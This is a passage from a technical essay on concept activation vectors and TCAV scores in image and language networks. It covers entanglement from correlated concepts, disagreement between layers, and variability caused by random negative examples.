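FastCAV can also fail as a detector. In one layer of ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, it detected a concept with 55% accuracy, while the support vector machine reached 95%. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 points for 2.8% of the CAVs, though FastCAV was more accurate in most of these cases. The paper suggests that where FastCAV is less accurate, the means may lie close together compared with the spread of the examples.

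Low accuracy of this kind doesn't show that the direction is wrong. If the correlation in the two-activation example were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the filter would classify over 99.9% of pictures correctly even though its direction would be 45 degrees off. The pattern would still classify only 69% correctly, despite having exactly the right direction. Analysts who choose the CAV with the highest classification accuracy may therefore choose a worse one for TCAV.

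Accuracy is the right criterion when the aim is to detect a concept. Pahde and colleagues give the example of post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which score a picture for each concept and then predict the class from those scores. They expect filter-CAVs to work better for these models. For TCAV, an analyst can use the classifier's accuracy on new pictures to check whether the layer encodes the concept, and then use the difference of means as the direction for the sensitivity score. But that direction also includes whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples.

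## When a CAV picks up a correlated concept

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, beards and neckties often appear together because most people with either are men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that CAVs for attributes that occur together tend to point in similar directions. A network that relied on neckties could then get a high TCAV score for "beard".

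A CAV is entangled when it is labeled with one concept but also responds to another. Under Nicolson and colleagues' strict definition, a CAV for concept $A$ is entangled with concept $B$ if every picture with $B$ has a higher dot product with the CAV than every picture without $B$. Real pictures rarely separate this cleanly, so comparing the average dot products of the two groups is more practical.

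### How co-occurrence enters the vector

Suppose that concept $A$ adds a fixed vector $u_A$ to the activations of any picture that contains it, that $B$ adds $u_B$, and that everything else is the same on average with and without $A$. If $p(B\mid A)$ is the share of the positive examples that also contain $B$, then the positive examples have a mean of $u_A+p(B\mid A)\,u_B$ plus a constant. The negative examples have a mean of $p(B\mid\text{not }A)\,u_B$ plus the same constant. The difference of means is therefore

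$$v_A=u_A+\big[p(B\mid A)-p(B\mid \text{not }A)\big]\,u_B.$$

If 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones contain $B$, then $v_A=u_A+0.6\,u_B$. Suppose a model uses only $B$, so its logit rises by 1 for a step of $u_B$ and doesn't change for a step of $u_A$. Its sensitivity to $v_A$, before scaling, is 0.6 on every input, so the TCAV score for $A$ is 1 even though the model ignores $A$.

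Collecting more pictures from the same source doesn't help, because the percentages stay the same. The imbalance doesn't have to be large, either. If the percentages were 51% and 49%, the sensitivity would be only 0.02, but TCAV uses only the sign, so the score would still be 1 with enough examples to average out the noise. Every other concept that is more or less common among the positive examples than the negative ones adds a similar term. Rane and colleagues point out that this is what statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

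*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) reported an early example of this error in a network trained to sort pictures of red and green bars into horizontal and vertical. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the network's output on average, whether or not colour was strongly linked to orientation. TCAV also rated colour as unimportant when both colours were equally common in both classes, but gave it a score of 1.0 when the link was strong.

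### What a classifier can suppress

Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts as part of the distractor, so a filter-CAV should cancel some of them. Let $u_A=(1,0)$ and $u_B=(0,1)$, and let each activation have noise with a variance of 0.01. The difference of means is (1, 0.6). Among pictures with the same label for $A$, the presence of $B$ still varies, which adds $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ to the variance of the second activation. The weights of the linear discriminant are then

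$$w\propto\left(\frac{1}{0.01},\ \frac{0.6}{0.17}\right)\propto(1,\ 0.035).$$

The filter cuts $B$'s share from 0.6 to about 0.035, because $B$ predicts $A$ much less reliably than the first activation does. With a noise variance of 1, the share would fall only to 0.52. The calculation also assumes a good estimate of the covariance, which small sets of examples can't provide.

If the model uses only $B$, even the filter-CAV's component of 0.035 along $B$ makes the sensitivity positive on every input, which gives a TCAV score of 1. The filter-CAV helps when the model also uses $A$. If the logit falls by 0.1 with $A$ and rises by 1 with $B$, the sensitivity is 0.5 for the pattern-CAV and −0.065 for the filter-CAV, so only the filter-CAV has the right sign for $A$. Filter-CAVs can therefore suppress correlated concepts that pattern-CAVs keep, even though pattern-CAVs are the better choice when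 the distractor is unrelated to the concept.

Measurements by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fit this account. Cosine similarity between CAVs for different objects averaged 0.206 for pattern-CAVs and 0.086 for filter-CAVs. But noise in the filter weights would also lower the similarity, and with random backgrounds the filter-CAVs were less than two percentage points more accurate than the pattern-CAVs.

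### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement by training a network on each of three versions of their computer-drawn Elements pictures. In the unlinked version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the partly linked version, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue. In the fully linked version, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red.

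The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the unlinked version, a small positive similarity in the partly linked version, and almost as much similarity in the fully linked version as two CAVs for the same concept. The negative similarities between colour CAVs also fit the formula, because green objects are rarer among the positive examples for "red" than among the negative ones.

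The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the unlinked version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the partly linked version, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high "red" score to the entangled CAV, because the network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in its test pictures.

But a network can use red without losing accuracy. For example, a network's logit might start at −5, gain 10 if the picture contains a striped triangle and gain 2 if it contains anything red. If the network predicts the class whenever the logit is positive, it never makes a mistake, even though red always raises the logit. Recolouring a green striped triangle red and measuring the change in the logit would be a more direct test of whether the network uses red.

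The network's training pictures and the CAV's examples followed the same rules, so the experiment also changed both at once. In the partly linked version, the positive examples for "red" were all red triangles. To separate the two causes, the researchers could have kept that network and fitted its "red" CAV to pictures from the unlinked version, which include red squares and circles. If the score then fell to neutral, the original examples would be the likely cause. If it stayed high, the network itself would probably be responding to red.

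Rane and colleagues kept the network fixed. They took a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a time stamp in training and added time stamps to test pictures, so that across the test sets the stamps increasingly coincided with a microscope-lens artifact that the classifier relied on. The time stamp's importance should have been zero. A TCAV-based score using pattern-CAVs gave it about 9% of the total importance throughout, and one using filter-CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across the test sets. Correlated examples can thus produce a score for a concept the network could not have learned. This makes Nicolson and colleagues' explanation plausible, but a network that did use red would also get a high score.

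### Accurate CAVs that follow the background

A classifier's accuracy on new pictures doesn't reveal entanglement if those pictures contain the same correlations. When $B$ appears in 80% of the positive examples of $A$ and 20% of the negative ones, a classifier that detects only $B$ is right about $A$ 80% of the time, an accuracy many analysts would accept for a CAV.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that ordinary CAVs depend heavily on context. They fitted new CAVs to the false positives of ordinary ones, and the new CAVs were almost as accurate. For a given object, the two kinds of CAV were also more alike than the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

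I think the similarity between the two CAVs is weaker evidence of reliance on the background than it seems. Both CAVs used the same negative examples, which makes the vectors more alike, and the false positives already scored highly on the first CAV. A "horse" CAV that ignored the background but mistook donkeys for horses could give a similar result. The drop in accuracy with random backgrounds is better evidence, because the object stays the same.

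As a remedy, they fitted CAVs that had to respond inside the object's outline. These CAVs depended less on the background but were less accurate. They scored 63% on ordinary pictures and 59% on pictures with random backgrounds. When each feature had the same weight at every position, they scored 73% and 61%.

An impure CAV can still separate broad groups of classes. The same researchers computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Whichever kind of CAV they used, the scores averaged about 0.7 for dog breeds and were close to 0.5 for most other classes. Some other animals, such as primates, had smaller peaks. An analyst would have less reason to trust these CAVs to show whether a network uses the dog or the lawn.

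Applying the CAV to pictures that contain $B$ but not $A$ is a better check than accuracy. In the example with $v_A=(1,0.6)$, such pictures score 0.6 higher on average than pictures with neither concept. Nicolson and colleagues made a similar comparison using Elements. Pictures of triangles scored about the same on the "red" CAV as random pictures in the unlinked version, but higher than random pictures in the other two versions.

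### Balancing the examples

The simplest fix is to make $B$ equally common in the positive and negative examples, so that the bracket in the formula is zero. With 100 pictures in each set and the 80% and 20% rates from before, the analyst can keep 20 pictures of each of the four combinations, discarding 120 of the 200. The analyst can also use only pictures without $B$. Delzer and Bender apply the same idea to shortcuts. They advise fitting a shortcut's CAV to pictures from a single class, because otherwise a pattern-CAV mixes the shortcut with the features that define the class.

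An analyst with labels for both concepts can also keep all the pictures and predict each activation from the two labels together. If the effects simply add up, the coefficients for $A$ estimate $u_A$ without the contribution from $B$. The price is more noise. If $r$ is the correlation between the labels, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2},$$

compared with uncorrelated labels. In the example, $r$ is 0.6 and the factor is about 1.6. At a correlation of 0.95 it is about 10.

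Classifiers also become less accurate when the correlation is strong. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained linear probes on two language models, using sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They gradually increased the correlation between pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science. The probes identified their concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well beyond it.

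When two concepts have a correlation of 1, every picture contains both or neither, so the examples determine only the sum $u_A+u_B$. If the sum is (1, 1), then $A$ could contribute (1, 0) and $B$ (0, 1), or the other way round, or each could contribute (0.5, 0.5). All three fit the data perfectly, so no method of computing the vector can identify the right one without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate the two contributions.

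New examples won't help if the network represents both concepts along the same direction. If $u_B=k\,u_A$ for some nonzero number $k$, then $w\cdot u_B=k\,(w\cdot u_A)$ for every vector $w$, so any vector that responds to one concept also responds to the other. This could happen in the fully linked version of Elements, where the network can do its task without distinguishing "red" from "triangle", and a CAV for either concept would be more accurately labelled "red triangle".

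Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, handles many correlated concepts at once. It finds combinations of concept labels that vary most strongly with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it ranks the labels by weight and credits each one only with the variation that higher-ranked labels have not explained. When two labels could explain the same variation, ICON gives all the credit to the one with the greater weight. The researchers call this a convention because the correct split can't be determined from the data.

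In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in the last hidden layer was 0.22 and the best alternative's was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. Part of ICON's advantage over CAVs may be because the known answers were shares of the layer's variation, which ICON estimates and TCAV doesn't.

A test on brain scans is more persuasive. A network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, and linear probes suggested that it used sex, body mass index and other health-related concepts. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. But ICON can only attribute the output to concepts the analyst has listed, and in hidden layers it measures which concepts the network encodes, which may not be the ones it uses.

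### Forcing the vectors apart

Erogullari and colleagues instead make the CAVs perpendicular after fitting them. They continue to adjust all the CAVs together, starting from pattern-CAVs, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)^2.$$

The first term keeps each vector close to its pattern, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on similarity. An optional weight lets the analyst target particular pairs.

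On CelebA, this made the CAVs almost perfectly perpendicular while the average AUC fell only slightly. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and declined most for "young". In a test on one network, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but much larger values ruined the CAVs because almost any set of perpendicular vectors then satisfies the objective.

The researchers use AUC to judge whether a CAV has the right direction, but a CAV can detect a concept well and still have the wrong direction. Their experiment with a planted shortcut is stronger evidence. They put a time stamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then put a white box on 50% of the stamped photographs and 10% of the unstamped ones. By the formula, the time-stamp CAV contains 0.4 times the box's effect. If, say, 15% of the people are blond, it also contains about 0.84 times the effect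 of blond hair, which the network had to recognise.

Removing the original CAV's direction from the activations raised accuracy slightly on stamped photographs but lowered it substantially on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular CAV's direction instead gave good accuracy on both. In a separate demonstration with an image generator, adding the original "necktie" CAV produced moustaches and glasses as well as a tie, while adding the perpendicular one produced the tie and little else.

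Whether the method finds the right direction depends on the true effects. In the earlier example, with $A$ and $B$ accompanying each other at the same rates, the two CAVs are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.88. Turning both outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If $B$'s effect were three times as large, the same procedure would leave the CAV for $A$ about 25 degrees off.

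Adjusting only one of the vectors can be worse. Removing the component of $A$'s CAV that lies along $B$'s CAV gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.6). For the model that uses only $B$, the TCAV score of $A$ then changes from 1 to 0, which is just as wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to remove the false-positive direction from a "car" CAV, which made roads and plants much less prominent in its visualisation. They suggest repeating the subtraction with several unwanted directions. The method works properly only if the unwanted vector doesn't contain the concept.

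Vectors with many entries can also become perpendicular without losing the unwanted concept. With a third activation, for example, the two CAVs could become (1, 0.6, 1.1) and (0.6, 1, −1.1). Their dot product is almost zero, but the first still contains 0.6 of $B$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ discourages solutions like this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect that a similarity penalty would be effective only if many CAVs were fitted together.

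*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes concept whitening, which instead changes the network by removing correlations between activations and aligning each concept with its own direction, preferably a single activation. This produces a different network, so an analyst can't use the method to explain the original one.

### When concepts should be similar

Perpendicular vectors make sense for concepts that can change independently, such as colour and shape. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives this from the condition that changing one concept must not affect another concept's classifier. In its setting, changing concept $j$ moves the activations along $w_j$, the weights of that concept's classifier, so the output of the classifier for concept $i$ stays the same only if $w_i\cdot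 w_j=0$. The argument doesn't apply to concepts that can't change independently.

For example, every mammal is an animal. If the network represents "mammal" as "animal" plus a perpendicular part of the same length, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Making them perpendicular would remove "animal" from "mammal". Earlier work reported that the extra part is nearly perpendicular to "animal". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) regards this as weak evidence, because even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

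The angle between two vectors also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without affecting the network's output. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the second activation turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) avoids this by comparing language-model vectors with a covariance-adjusted product, $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y$. According to the paper, this product should be near zero only for concepts that can vary separately.

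Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend computing the similarities between all the CAVs and checking them against the relationships one would expect, rather than requiring every similarity to be low. In an ImageNet network, "field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", which is reasonable. "Sidewalk" was most similar to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a path or road. Concepts with opposite meanings should not be each other's closest match, as they were in the melanoma study.

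It helps to put the correlations between the concept labels next to this table, as Erogullari and colleagues do. If two CAVs are similar and their labels are strongly correlated, the analyst should balance the examples and refit the CAVs. If the new CAVs are still similar, the likely causes are shared negative examples, a real relationship between the concepts, or a network that doesn't fully distinguish them.

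## Why different layers give different answers

The problems so far can arise within a single layer, but the analyst's choice of layer can also turn a concept's apparent influence from positive to negative. Each layer has its own activations and needs its own CAV, so testing "striped" at eight layers produces eight CAVs and eight TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed studies that apply CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision and found that almost none checked how such effects might change their results.

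### Layer consistency

Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activations into a later layer's, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the CAVs for one concept at the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs layer-consistent if, for the activations $a$ of every input,

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2.$$

Adding $v_1$ at the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as adding $v_2$ at the later one. They prove that this is possible only if $f$ has the form

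$$f(a)=Ma+b+g(a),$$

where $Ma+b$ is linear and $g$ is periodic along the CAV, meaning that $g(a+v_1)=g(a)$. To see why, choose a matrix $M$ with $Mv_1=v_2$ and subtract $Ma$ from $f(a)$. Adding $v_1$ to the activations raises both terms by $v_2$, so the difference between them stays the same.

In practice, $f$ would have to be linear in the direction of the CAV, because a network is unlikely to contain a function that repeats at exact intervals of the CAV. A single ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is enough to break this linearity. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ matches both changes.

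The researchers then used ResNet-50, a standard image network, to measure the distance between the two sides of the first equation, which they call the consistency error. For "striped", the ordinary CAVs had a smaller error than random CAVs or random directions, so CAVs at different layers have something in common. But their error was larger than that of the best $v_2$ the researchers could find by gradient descent, and even that vector's error was above zero. Passing $v_1$ through $f$ didn't produce a consistent vector either. Because the search kept $v_1$ fixed, it suggests that this CAV has no exact counterpart at the later layer, but it doesn't rule out a consistent pair with a different $v_1$.

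### How scores come to disagree

TCAV uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so two layers can give the same score without being consistent in this strict sense. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute the class logit from the earlier and the later activations. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla h_1(a)\cdot v_1=\nabla h_2(f(a))\cdot\big(J(a)\,v_1\big),$$

where the matrix $J(a)$ holds the rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. The earlier CAV is therefore equivalent to the later direction $J(a)\,v_1$, which can be different for every picture, whereas $v_2$ is the same for all of them. The scores are sure to agree only if the two directions give sensitivities of the same sign.

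CAVs from two layers can give sensitivities with opposite signs, as an invented example shows. Random pictures have the activations (1, −3) and striped ones have (2, −2). The next layer applies a ReLU to each activation, giving (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 1) before the ReLU and (1, 0) after it. Zebras have two positive activations, such as (3, 2), and the zebra logit is the first activation after the ReLU minus twice the second. The gradient for zebras is therefore (1, −2) at both layers. Their sensitivity to the concept is −1 before the ReLU and 1 after it, so the TCAV score changes from 0 to 1, although both CAVs separate the examples perfectly. The sign changes because the ReLU sets the second activation to zero in the example pictures, which removes the concept's effect on it, but leaves that activation unchanged in the zebras.

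Nicolson and colleagues found that two layers gave contradictory answers in a network trained on Elements, their dataset of computer-drawn pictures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in the fourth of six convolutional layers and a negative one in the fifth. The classifiers used to compute the CAVs were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between the two answers. Given the dataset's design, a cross is no evidence for a red square, so the positive score is the more suspicious of the two.

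In ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while the earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Accuracy was above 96% throughout. The late-layer result makes sense for tigers, but leopards have spots, so the CAV there may represent patterned fur more than stripes.

To find out how common disagreement is, the researchers took the share $q$ of layers whose significant scores lay above the average score of random CAVs, and computed

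$$|2q-1|.$$

This is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Agreement of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

With a mean agreement of 0.841, about 92% of layers are on the majority side. If eight layers fell on either side by chance, the mean would be about 0.27, so layers usually agree. But for almost one in four pairs on Elements, agreement was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The measure also misses some disagreement because it uses only significant scores. A concept with a significant effect in one layer and none in the others can still score a perfect 1.

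### The last hidden layer

Many image networks finish by averaging each feature over all positions and computing the logits as weighted sums of the averages. At the averaged layer, the logit of class $k$ is $w_k\cdot a+b_k$. Its gradient is $w_k$ for every picture, so the TCAV score is

$$\text{TCAV}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_k\cdot v>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The α-TCAV method of Schnoor and colleagues replaces the yes/no count with a smooth function of the sensitivity, so it would also reflect the size of $w_k\cdot v$.

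Averaging the scores of many CAVs can still give a value between 0 and 1, but its meaning is different. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "necktie" counts towards the class "not blond" in several networks trained on CelebA photographs. At the last convolutional layer of Inception-v3, where only linear steps remain, 30 CAVs from support vector machines had a mean score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. These figures match 16 CAVs scoring 1, meaning that neckties raise the "not blond" logit for everyone, and 14 scoring 0, meaning that they raise it for no one. The mean therefore reflects disagreement among the CAVs, not an effect that holds for about half the people.

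Aslam and colleagues use the averaged layer in place of the layers before it, because a single dot product there replaces a pass through the network for every picture of the class. In their measurements, this cut the running time by 12.5% to 32%. The reduction is modest because the analyst still has to fit the CAV.

The substitution works only if the earlier layers would have given similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure this as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores. They recommend pattern-CAVs, under the name SignalCAV, and compare them with support vector machines. The results for ResNet-50 were:

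| Layers before the averaged layer | CelebA, pattern-CAV | Skin lesions, pattern-CAV | Drawn shapes, pattern-CAV | ImageNet, pattern-CAV | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

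Aslam and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between layers comes from the choice of classifier. Across three image networks and four datasets, agreement between layers exceeded 0.75 in 45 of 60 comparisons with pattern-CAVs and in 35 of 60 with support vector machines. In a language model that detects toxic comments, agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with pattern-CAVs, but only 0.440 to 0.697 with support vector machines.

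The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. In ResNet-50, that row's layer feeds directly into the averaging step, which is linear. Averaging the layer's pattern-CAV over all positions therefore gives the pattern-CAV of the averaged layer. Both have the same sensitivity, so if the analyst uses the same examples for both, the two scores must be equal whatever the network has learned.

The exceptions are also serious. An agreement of 0.244 means the scores differed by 0.756 on average, so the substitute usually gave nearly the opposite answer. In DenseNet-121, another image network, agreement on CelebA was only 0.200 for the layer closest to the averaged one. For ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines because their scores agree better. But this chooses the classifier by how well it supports the shortcut, and a classifier can give consistent scores across layers and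 still be wrong.

In the necktie test, pattern-CAVs gave "necktie" a score of 1.000 for "not blond" in every layer of all three networks. Aslam and colleagues take this as the correct direction because 99.35% of the blond people in CelebA wear no necktie. But the same correlation makes the pattern-CAV point partly away from blond hair, so it could score 1 in every layer even if the networks ignored neckties.

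### Different versions of a concept

Kim and colleagues expected layers to differ and treated the differences as a finding. In their results, the influence of stripes on "zebra" appeared in earlier layers, while the influence of a racial concept on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. Colour classifiers were accurate throughout the network, and object classifiers improved in later layers, so the researchers proposed using accuracy to estimate where a network learns each concept. They also regarded scores near the output as measuring a more direct influence on the prediction.

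Nicolson and colleagues likewise suggest that each layer's CAV represents a different component of the concept, so TCAV scores from different layers would measure sensitivity to different things. As evidence, they adjusted random noise until its activations matched a CAV as closely as possible. For "car", the CAVs from earlier layers produced boxy shapes unrecognisable as cars, while those from later layers produced whole sections of cars. A network could well respond positively to boxes and negatively to car parts, in which case the scores would disagree without either being wrong.

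This explanation justifies the scores but not their labels. If an early CAV represents boxy shapes, an analyst who reports its score as the influence of "car" is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. The explanation also can't account for every disagreement. In the ReLU example, the scores differ because the zebras activate a part of the network that the example pictures don't, not because the two layers contain different components of "striped".

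There is also a limit to how much the correct answers can differ between layers. Suppose a small edit adds stripes to a zebra picture and changes the earlier activations by $d$. The later activations then change by $J(a)\,d$, and by the chain rule both layers give the same change in the logit. If the two layers' CAVs give opposite signs for that picture, at least one of them doesn't represent the edit's effect on it. Disagreement between layers is therefore often due to a problem with a vector rather than to how the network processes the concept.

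### Training the scores to agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat the disagreement as a defect to remove. Their method combines the CAVs from all layers into one global CAV in three stages:

1. For each layer, they train an encoder that compresses the CAVs to a common length and a decoder that restores them.
2. They train another network to bring the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together across layers, and to keep them apart from random CAVs.
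3. They merge the aligned vectors into one, decode it back into each layer, and compute the TCAV scores there.

The merging network minimises a weighted sum of two terms, with three times as much weight on the first:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{var}}\,\text{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L)+\lambda_{\text{cons}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}.$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are the TCAV scores at the $L$ layers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ penalises vectors that differ from the layers' own aligned CAVs. The variance alone would be a poor target, because a score of 0.5 in every layer would minimise it.

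The scores did become much more uniform. The table shows the mean over layers for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Network | Concept | Separate CAVs | Global CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) |
| GoogleNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) |
| GoogleNet | Dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.373 (0.019) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.597 (0.050) |
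| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.597 (0.049) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 (0.095) | 0.628 (0.031) |

The smaller spread mainly shows that the training worked, since the method directly minimises the variance of these scores. He and colleagues also report that irrelevant concepts no longer get inflated scores, and in GoogleNet the scores for zigzags and dots did fall. But in ResNet50V2 the global CAV rates zigzags as highly as stripes for zebras, and in MobileNetV2 it rates them slightly higher. With separate CAVs, an analyst could have seen from the variation between layers not to read much into that small difference, but the global CAV removes most of that variation while keeping the odd ranking.

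He and colleagues also compared maps of where each concept appears in a picture. For "striped", the global CAV's map was more concentrated on the zebra's body, while the original method also marked parts of the sky. This suggests that combining layers can reduce noise in the vector, but it doesn't show that the score is right. A better test would apply the method to networks with known answers, such as those trained on Elements, and check whether the agreed score is closer to the truth than the separate layers' scores.

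Agreement between CAVs from different layers is better evidence when they weren't trained to agree, but it still isn't strong evidence. All the CAVs come from the same example pictures, so they can share the same flaw, as the consistent scores in the melanoma study showed.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers, which at least reveals conflicts such as the opposite scores for rulers in that study. The analyst should choose the layers before seeing any scores and report all of them, since every extra layer adds another chance of a false positive. If the analyst can edit the concept in pictures of the class, they can also measure how the logit changes and check which layers' sensitivities have the right sign. If none do, there may be no single direction at those layers that represents the concept in these pictures, as Pfau and colleagues found for textures on clothes.

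## How random draws make CAVs and TCAV scores vary

An analyst can fix the network, the layer and the positive examples and still get a different TCAV score on the next run. Two steps involve chance. The analyst draws the negative examples at random from a large collection, and many programs train the classifier from a random starting point or visit the examples in random order. (Retraining the network itself would add further variation.)

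The random choice of negative examples seems to affect the results far more than randomness in training the classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau tested a small network that predicts income, and when they varied only the seed used to initialize the classifier, the results hardly changed. They used logistic regression, though, so randomness in training could matter more for other classifiers.

### How fast the vector settles

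To measure how much a CAV varies from draw to draw, Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variances of its entries:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(v_j).$$

The trace of a CAV's covariance matrix is zero only if every draw gives the same vector. For CAVs scaled to length 1, the trace equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two independently drawn CAVs.

For the difference of means, the effect of the number of random negatives $N$ takes one line to derive. If the positive examples stay fixed, only the mean of the negatives varies, and the mean of $N$ independent draws has $1/N$ of the variance of a single draw. With $\Sigma^{-}$ as the covariance of the negatives' activations,

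$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-})}{N}.$$

Doubling the number of negative examples halves the variance of the CAV. The typical distance between a CAV and its average is the square root of that variance, so halving the distance takes four times as many negative examples.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that logistic regression has the same $1/N$ rate when the positives stay fixed and the negatives grow without limit. The proof needs four assumptions:

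- Random examples lie on every side of the positive examples' mean, so no flat boundary through that mean has all of them on one side.
- The classifier's offset falls at a steady rate as the negatives come to outnumber the positives.
- The weights approach some fixed vector.
- Extreme activations are rare enough.

The theorem relies heavily on the third assumption. It shows how fast the vector settles if it does settle, but not that it will. Wenkmann and Garreau give similar results for support vector machines and for concept activation regions.

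They then tested the rate on image classifiers, the income network, two language models (BERT and SmolLM2) and two models that combine images and text (CLIP and LLaVA-1.5). They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They report that variability fell roughly as $1/N$ in every model.

The fitted curves are less uniform than that. Each has the form $a/N+b$, where $b$ is the variability that would remain however many negatives the analyst added. In one layer of ResNet-50, the curve for the difference of means falls from 0.73 at $N=10$ to 0.03 at $N=300$, and the curve for logistic regression falls from 0.87 to 0.13. The curve for the hinge loss, which the original TCAV code uses by default, falls only from 0.79 to 0.50. If the hinge-loss CAVs have length 1, two of them fitted to different sets of 300 negatives would still be about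 60 degrees apart on average. Training the classifier may add to this variability, since the default program learns in small random steps.

### Why the score can stay noisy

For a single picture the gradient is fixed, so the variance of the sensitivity score also falls as $1/N$. The variance of the TCAV score does not have to fall at the same rate, because the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivity scores. In many of the experiments, its variance fell at first and then levelled off.

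Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. A large class doesn't average out their sign changes, because every input's sensitivity is computed with the same CAV, and one unlucky draw can flip many signs together. If the signs for 100 borderline zebra pictures were independent, the share of positive ones would typically be within about 0.05 of one half. In the extreme case, where only linear steps follow the layer, the sensitivities of all the pictures change sign together.

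Borderline inputs are probably not the whole explanation. The fitted curves for one layer of BERT, trained to judge film reviews, imply these values:

| How the CAV was computed | Variability of the CAV, N = 10 | N = 300 | Standard deviation of the TCAV score, N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
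| Hinge loss | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The score stayed noisy where the vector was still unstable. With the difference of means, both the vector and the score became stable. The comparison isn't conclusive because each method has its own borderline inputs, but it suggests that part of the plateau comes from unstable vectors. Aslam and colleagues, who attribute much of the variation to the classifier, found a similar gap on skin lesions in ResNet-50. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.27 with support vector machines and 0.11 with the difference of means.

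### A model of a single vote

Schnoor and colleagues use a simple model to separate the effects. For one fixed picture, they treat the sensitivity score as normally distributed,

$$S\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right),$$
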